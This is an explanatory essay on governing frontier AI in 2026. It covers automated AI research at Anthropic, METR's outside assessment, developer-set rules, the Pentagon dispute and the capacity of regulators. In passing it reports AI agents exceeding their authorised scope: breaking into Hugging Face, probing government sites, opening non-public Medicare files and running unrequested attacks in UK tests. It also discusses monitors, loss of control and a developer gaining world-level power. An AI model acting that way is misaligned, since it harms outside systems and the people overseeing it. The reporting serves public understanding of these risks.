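# Governing Advanced AI: Capable Institutions or the Defaults of Whoever Builds It First

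## The question and the terms it needs

Advanced AI governance is the study and practice of shaping the laws, institutions and norms that govern how people develop and use the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* defines the field's aims as helping the world choose what role these systems will play in its future and helping it through the transition. For years, much of this work dealt with systems that nobody had yet built. The debate changed in 2026, as AI companies began to report that their own models were speeding up the development of the next ones. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to slow the improvement of its models so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude models. Others want development to stop altogether,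 and some see no reason to slow down.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, draft a contract and explain a proof, whereas earlier AI programs each did one job. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was a frontier model in November 2026. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that it had just passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with a score of 65.

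Developers train such a model by running text, images and other data through a very large network of adjustable numbers, while a procedure nudges the numbers until the network's outputs improve. The finished numbers are the model weights. They are stored in a file, so anyone who copies it can run the model, given enough hardware. The Chinese company Baidu published the weights of a new model in November. Anthropic guards its own weights, and it postponed training its next model from November to January 2027 partly to protect them, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

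Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. They measure it in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A company that runs twice as many identical chips for the same length of time uses twice the compute.

Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour follow the intentions of the people responsible for it. Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) to make a program pass its tests. An aligned agent fixes the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests and leave the program broken.

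Loss of control means that AI systems pursue their own course in ways people can no longer correct or stop. For example, a model might copy its weights to computers around the world and keep working there after its developer had switched off the original. In 2026, AI agents being tested entered outside websites, but these incidents fell well short of loss of control. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reported no major consequences from them so far.

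Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a loop in which a company hands much of its coding and experimenting to its AI, so the next and stronger model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still, and each round leaves people less time to check the new model before it starts on its successor. Writers use the term in two senses, which causes much confusion about whether the process has begun. Amodei uses it broadly to mean "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026), which is already under way. Others reserve it for a system that designs its successor without human involvement, also called "full recursive self-improvement".

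A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. A system that outperformed the best mathematicians, surgeons, lawyers and military planners, each at their own work, would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess. Superintelligence and self-improvement can each occur without the other, although Common Dreams, an American news site, makes self-improvement part of its definition. Human researchers could in principle build a superintelligence themselves, and a self-improving line of models could stall before reaching that level.

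### Who builds frontier models

A few American companies build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese companies, including Baidu, are behind. Anthropic, judging its own competitors, estimates that the main American developers are often a few months apart and that the large Chinese developers trail it by six to twelve months, as Dima reported from an AFP dispatch in December.

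The main reason for the small number is compute. *Advanced AI Governance* lists ten routes that researchers have proposed to advanced AI, including evolutionary search and the emulation of a human brain in software. The direct route, applying more computing power and data to existing methods, has drawn the most sustained attention. It relies on scaling laws, which are regular relations between the compute put into a model and the model's performance. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, claims that more than a decade of evidence supports them. If these relations hold, developers must spend more on each generation than on the last to stay at the frontier, and a university group or small firm may understand the methods well but lack the chips.

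A second barrier may be forming. In October 2026 Anthropic had three internal models that were better than any the public had seen, according to Rodriguez, and its researchers were using such models in their own work. A newcomer would have to do the same research with weaker models.

### Capability in late 2026

Some results give an idea of how capable advanced AI is. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, PYMNTS reported. Rodriguez cites a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years before AI helped settle it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he worked out with Claude, but nobody had verified it when Common Dreams reported the claim.

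The more important measure for governance is the share of AI research that AI now does, because it affects how soon the next models arrive. Anthropic has published several such figures.

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from about 1% in March. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (Vlădescu, 2026) describes the method. One Claude agent identified some 15,000 research tasks in internal messages and documents, a second examined how people and models had done each one, and a third graded AI's part on a six-level scale from none to full autonomy. "Leads" means that AI did most of the work while a person supervised. No task reached full autonomy. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic's own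 model did the grading. The steep rise is probably more informative than the level, though even the rise is exact only if the grader's bias stayed constant.

Anthropic's figures on productivity are less certain. *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because lines of code measure only quantity. By the autumn, staff who used the strongest internal model estimated in interviews and informal polls that they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI.

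On 5 November METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published the closest thing to an outside check, after about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The main evidence is scores on an index that combines many capability tests. Since October 2025 the scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall range is wider, from 1.3 to 3. The group ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. By simple arithmetic, Anthropic would be improving its models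 at roughly 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution.

The twofold figure refers to the pace at which models improve, while the twelvefold figure that staff reported is how much faster they feel they get through their own work. Staff may overestimate their gains, and faster work on many tasks need not improve models at the same rate.

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the acceleration may not extend beyond them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers can see only part of the basis for METR's judgement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders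 cannot test them. METR's finding still deserves more weight than Anthropic's own reports because METR takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access and free use of their models.

Five days later, Anthropic went further. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would otherwise have taken two. In an amended share prospectus of 10 November, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company wrote that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to being able to replace the company's whole research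 staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, thought it more likely that they had not.

Older evidence from outside Anthropic points the same way. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), the research institute Epoch AI fitted competing trend lines to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each line predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch traced the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

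Full recursive self-improvement had not happened by the time of METR's assessment. METR believed in October that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life" to the group. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Vlădescu reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used to expect AI that builds itself by the end of 2028 and now thinks 2027 is more likely.

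### The question in two parts

The first part of the question is whether people can build institutions that govern AI development, or whether the only options are the ones public argument often offers, which are to stop or to accept that superintelligence will come. These institutions would be public bodies able to see what developers do, understand it, decide in time, enforce the decision and answer for it. Time is the obvious difficulty. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes AI development as outpacing government oversight and even the companies' own safety measures. Congress can take several years to act, as Amodei noted in June, and models change beyond recognition in that time. Meanwhile, developers make the decisions themselves. Anthropic wrote its own threshold for dangerous acceleration, judged for itself when it had met it, and chose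 how much of the evidence to make public.

The second part is whether a rival state that moves faster changes the answer. A law binds only the developers within its reach. If one country slows its companies and another does not, the second may catch up or take the lead, and would then have more say over how the most capable systems behave and who may use them. This worry applies to a slower pace as well as to a ban, though a longer delay gives the rival more time to gain ground. The two states are the United States and China. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as fearmongering.

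People in this debate hold four broad positions:

- **Halt.** Its supporters want a ban on developing superintelligence, or on AI training above a set size, until stated conditions are met, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist.
- **Acceptance.** Its supporters expect superintelligent machines to cure diseases, end scarcity and make discoveries that would take people centuries, and so want development to go ahead.
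- **Pacing under public institutions.** Its supporters want the law to slow frontier development enough for safeguards to keep up without stopping it, as Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.
- **Doubt.** Its supporters do not believe that superintelligence is near, among them the investor Ben Horowitz, who said that four conditions for models to build improved successors remain unmet, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026), and the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who locates the danger in the people who control the software.

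## What it means to be governed by a developer's defaults

A developer default is a choice by an AI developer that works as a rule for others because no public body has set a different one. Anthropic's threshold for dangerous acceleration is an example. The term excludes choices that affect nobody outside the company, such as its office furniture, and rules set by a public body, such as a legal speed limit.

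### The main kinds

| Default | Example | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles used in training | Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Everyone who uses the model | The developer, by training the model again |
| Usage policy | No use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans | Customers, through their contracts | The developer, or both sides where a customer has negotiated its own terms |
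| Decision to release or withhold | OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers | Anyone who wants the model | The developer |
| Danger threshold | The point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress | The developer's staff | At Anthropic, the board |
| Training schedule | Anthropic's move of its next training run from November to January | The developer's staff | The developer's management |
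| Internal use before release | Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps with research | The developer's staff | The developer's management |

A developer's written principles reach the most people. Anthropic trains Claude on a public document it calls a constitution, and that training shapes every conversation, whether or not the user has read the document. A usage policy works through a contract, and a customer who breaks the policy can lose access.

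A developer's thresholds, schedules and rules on internal use formally bind only its staff. In effect they also govern the public, because they determine how much risk people face and how much time they have to prepare.

A developer can change most of these choices within a day. Principles trained into a model take longer to change, and publishing a model's weights cannot be undone because copies stay on other people's computers.

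### Neighbouring ideas

A technical standard, such as the shape of a plug, usually comes from an organisation in which many firms and experts have a say, while a developer default is written by one company alone. The two can become more alike. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, suggests that standards organisations and auditors could review developers' safety arguments until governments do so.

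Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. A default arises where no regulator has decided, though it can later become law. This has partly happened with safety policies. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built on them. Copying a company's rule is not in itself capture, since the rule may be good, but it becomes capture if officials keep the rule because it suits the companies.

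Unlike a deliberate seizure of power, a default can govern people without anyone intending to rule. An engineer who makes a model refuse certain chemistry questions may want only to prevent poisonings, but the refusal also applies to honest chemists.

Finally, some outcomes are nobody's choice. Anthropic can reschedule its own training run, but the speed of the whole industry results from each company reacting to the others. Anthropic gave this as its reason for the most disputed change to a safety policy in 2026.

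### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional commitments, in September 2023. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would need stricter safeguards before going further. If the company could not put them in place in time, it would pause.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. It argued that a careful developer that stopped alone would let "the developers with the weakest protections" set the pace, and would lose its own ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it also made the change because its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and because the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It cited the research organisation RAND, which described the strictest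 security level in the field, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended this to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had therefore doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They think it better to be honest about this than to keep a promise the company would break, and they note that Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place. But they also point out that the pledge was useful because a company that has promised to pause damages its reputation if it releases a dangerous model anyway. Other companies may now weaken their own promises.

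Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay. It will delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with similarly capable models can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, where pausing would hurt the company most. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

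Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part of the board. The decision needs the approval of the board and the Trust only when it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create the same risk anyway.

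Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. One revision strengthened outside checks by letting the Trust demand an external review of the company's risk reports. Another, in July, changed the threshold for dangerous acceleration. Under the new definition, the threshold is not crossed if AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles grow and keep overall progress level. Anthropic had a reason for the change, since level progress is not the runaway process that the threshold is meant to detect, but it was redefining a threshold that binds the company itself.

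No law required Anthropic to pledge a pause or stopped it from dropping the pledge. The laws Anthropic lists, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has a separate document for that purpose. The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

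### OpenAI's limits and pauses

OpenAI's defaults in the summer and autumn of 2026 were mostly responses to incidents. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

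In September, OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, but restricted the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. There is a good case for the restriction, because a model that finds flaws for a hospital's security team can find the same flaws for a criminal. But it also means OpenAI decides which security teams get the best tools. Governments make comparable decisions when they license explosives or dangerous drugs.

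A wider pause in training followed in late September. OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

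These pauses are better evidence of restraint than a written policy, because OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch. They also show that developers can act faster than any outside authority. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring alerts its security staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pauses the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar tool and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Because outside inspectors could not match this speed, even strict public rules would probably leave some decisions to the companies.

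OpenAI set its own limits on Astra and chose its own pauses, which the laws described above did not prescribe. It decided how long each pause would last, what it would cover and what would end it, and it could have reversed any of these decisions overnight. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing some of their work but "neither is stopping".

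### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the initial stage of its next training run, by at least six weeks. No incident prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called six weeks a substantial concession, given how close together the American developers are.

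Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, which gives staff a short time to examine it first. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as his own company's wait. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the gap to pressure from investors. Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait.

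*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start. The 14-day rule exempts work on safety, alignment and security, and Anthropic decides what counts as that work and what counts as research that makes models more capable. The two are hard to separate because some work, such as a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, could make a model both safer and more capable.

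This criticism is largely right, though it overstates how little outsiders can know. In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as the newsletter concedes. Amodei also says that evaluators with employee-like access have begun work at the company. They could probably tell whether a training run had started, but they are there because Anthropic invited them.

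The delay appears to have had practical effects. Amodei says it freed staff who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company is also building computing systems that better protect its model weights from theft, and that it has paused the general release of new frontier models. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that same day, so the price is a poor guide to what the delay cost.

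No law required the delay or the wait, and the White House Accord that Anthropic signed in September leaves companies to police themselves. Anthropic could end both at any time. Anthropic also makes the much larger decision of whether to stop building AI. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

### The Pentagon contests a default

The US defence department's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when a state objects to a default. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. This chronology comes from Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic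 seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had put the two restrictions into both its contract terms and Claude itself. Amodei argued that current AI is too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons. In remarks quoted by DW, he accepted that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions", using the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. But he thought AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was already illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

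The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. The Pentagon's position has a democratic basis, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's board. Anthropic's position is that a supplier may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. But most suppliers lose control of a product once they deliver it, whereas an AI developer can keep restrictions working inside it.

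The department threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial production, to make Anthropic hand over an unrestricted Claude, according to Fortune (2026). On 4 March 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, barring defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

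The courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

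Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

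No law required Anthropic to put the two restrictions in its contracts. It could delete the clauses in a day, but removing the restrictions from Claude itself would take longer. After nine months, the state had punished the company that set the default, but the dispute had produced no public rule on when AI may control a weapon. The September ruling covered only defence work, and Claude's two restrictions remained in place.

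### Could the first developer end up governing everyone?

So far, defaults have governed particular uses of AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a much larger possibility. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) could become a de facto world government. It presents the note as work in progress and the recommendations as weakly held. The argument has four premises:

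1. **Alignment is achievable.** The project can make its AGI follow the principles it chooses.
2. **The project keeps the final say.** It must decide which principles to train into the AGI. The obvious arrangement gives its governing board the last word whenever the principles are unclear or need changing, so the board controls the AGI and its successors.
3. **Progress then becomes very fast.** The AGI does AI research, and this soon leads to superintelligence.
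4. **Superintelligence brings overwhelming power.** The project could automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly or disarm other states without bloodshed, unless others stop it soon enough.

If all four premises hold, the project decides for a time what happens to the world. It might hand power back, but that would be its own decision. The second premise describes a developer default of the kind in the table, and the third and fourth make that default something like a constitution for the world.

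The second premise already fits present practice fairly well, and it is also where a company could most easily limit itself. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers of very capable models restrict what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with them. But this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own.

Fast followers are a problem for the third and fourth premises. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, that lead equals about six months of progress at the previous year's pace, which is far too little to overpower a state. At twenty times the old pace, it would equal five years of progress, and the rival might speed up just as much and still arrive three months too late. A short lead therefore protects the world only while progress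 stays moderately fast, though nobody has observed progress close to twenty times the old pace. Theft of the model weights could also erase the lead at once.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, make it easier to avoid another developer's defaults today. Someone who dislikes Claude's restrictions can run such a model and remove many of its safeguards. Open-weight models do less to address Forethought's concern, because a published model helps others resist only if it is close to the strongest one. Anthropic has kept several of its best models inside the company. A developer far enough ahead might also stop others from catching up, and Forethought lists sabotage, persuasion and force as possible means.

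The state's power over companies is the best reason to doubt that a private company would end up in charge. Forethought thinks a company is less likely to take charge than a government or a group of governments, because the company's own government can monitor it and take it over by force. The Pentagon dispute partly supports this. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic within weeks, long before the courts could settle whether it had the right to. But it did not get the unrestricted model it wanted, and in November Anthropic completed the largest stock market launch on record.

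A state takeover would not remove the danger, however, because the government would then control the AI. Forethought expects a government to step in if a company gets close to building advanced AI, and fears this would lead to a hasty national project that excludes other countries. It would prefer a project that several democracies plan together beforehand. Each member country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible assurances of their sovereignty, which would give them less reason to steal the model weights or attack.

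The main argument for having several governments share control is that they can block one another. Forethought illustrates this with a simple calculation. If each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat, and four leaders would have to agree, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes the leaders' inclinations are independent. A war or a shared political movement could push allied leaders the same way, and if they always moved together, the chance would be 20%. The true figure is somewhere in between, so sharing control helps, but perhaps much less than the calculation suggests.

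Forethought's own reasoning also implies a drawback to a joint project. Other countries could restrain a single government by threatening war or by withholding parts needed to make chips. They would find it harder to restrain a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain. Although a joint project is less likely to turn into an autocracy, it is therefore more likely to reach the position of a world government.

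Forethought would also give the project a time limit, after which its members would have to renegotiate how to govern it. The proposal follows the example of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim agreements. Waiting would let people design the permanent arrangement after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. But if the project held overwhelming power, nobody outside it could force it to keep to the limit. The members would have to enforce the limit on one another, which they could do only if no government controlled the AI alone in the meantime.

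## What capable governance requires and how much of it exists

Capable governance means public institutions that could replace developers' defaults with rules of their own and uphold them. This requires five abilities, and strength in one cannot make up for the lack of another. For example, a regulator with the power to impose large fines can do little about an incident it never hears of.

| Ability | What it means | An example from aviation |
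|---|---|---|
| See | Officials learn what developers build, how they use it internally and what goes wrong | Airlines report near misses |
| Understand | Officials can judge the risk for themselves | Government engineers can tell whether a crack in a wing is dangerous |
| Decide in time | Officials decide while the decision can still change the outcome | The regulator grounds an aircraft type before it crashes again |
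| Enforce | Officials can make a company comply when compliance is costly | An airline that flies grounded aircraft loses its licence |
| Answer to the public | Officials explain their decisions and can lose their posts or powers over bad ones | Legislators question the head of the regulator after a crash |

### Seeing what developers do

As of 2026, governments learn most of what they know about frontier models from the developers. The European Union goes furthest in making developers share information. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess large-scale risks, including loss of control, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

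Developers' compliance has been mixed. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the hacking incidents before disclosing them publicly in July. But the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). For a reporting duty to help, someone must be able to detect missing reports.

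In October the AI Office sent both companies formal questions after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked further questions, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Almost four months after the first disclosures, Europe's regulator apparently still lacked a reliable count. Uuk also summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, who point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to verify such claims itself, such as how much compute a developer used and how its model scored in tests.

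Employees can fill part of the gap. The AI Office runs a reporting tool that lets engineers and contractors send information and answer follow-up questions anonymously, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

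California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models that the public cannot yet use. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. But loss of control counts as one only if it kills or injures someone. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a company's servers without injuring anyone may fit neither category.

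Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, can see the most. Amodei called for them in September, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to admit them. METR's stay at Anthropic showed that outsiders can learn a lot this way, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could read. A company that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave. Banking has a firmer arrangement. American supervisors have long stationed examiners at the largest banks, and those examiners report their findings to the government even if the bank objects.

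### Understanding it

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, often before release, under agreements with the developers. In September it reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, tested with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on systems outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. These were simulations without the usual safeguards, so they measure what the model might do if the safeguards failed. A government that relied on a developer's own safety report would have to trust the developer to run such a test and publish the result.

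The institute lacks legal power. The British government's September update on its AI plans listed no bill on frontier models, so the institute depends on developers' consent and cannot stop a release. The Astra result became public 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out the model.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also tests models by agreement. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary system that lets the government examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

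The EU's AI Office has legal powers but few staff. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express reported that it employs about 125 people, who oversee developers from OpenAI to China's DeepSeek. Anthropic alone moved more engineers than that to security and related work this year. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks the office has nowhere near enough staff for the risks.

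Britain has more expertise than power over developers, and the opposite is true of the EU. Officials also need access to the model itself. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders, and an EU official admitted to The New Indian Express that this could happen again. Hiring more experts would not solve this, because another government controls access.

### Deciding in time

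In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei argues that AI capability grows exponentially with compute. Within four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. If the trend lasts another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Congress may take longer than that to pass a law, so one it starts now could come after the systems it was meant to govern. Amodei thought the steps governments were taking at the time were at least a year behind.

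Lawmakers also have to decide when to act, a problem social scientists call the Collingridge dilemma. If they act early, they may target the wrong dangers, because nobody yet knows what form the dangers will take. If they wait until the dangers are clear, the technology may be too entrenched to change. Amodei says Anthropic ran into this problem with its own safety policy, where 95% of the effort under a rigid list of requirements can go to items that turn out to matter little, while the list omits some of the largest risks.

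Anthropic at first supported laws that only required developers to disclose their procedures, tests and incidents. By June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the dangers were clear enough to justify binding rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

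Amodei's argument is convincing about legislation but less convincing about governance as a whole, because regulators can use an existing law far faster than legislators can pass a new one. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, using powers Congress had given it long before.

The AI Act shows the same difference. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021 and gained the power to enforce it against general-purpose models 1,929 days later, on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

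AI changed a great deal in those five years. METR measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this time had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. At that rate, it grew about 900-fold between the Act's proposal and its enforcement, as from one minute to fifteen hours. The Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations.

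### Two incidents, counted in days

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October, 110 days after the agent opened the files.

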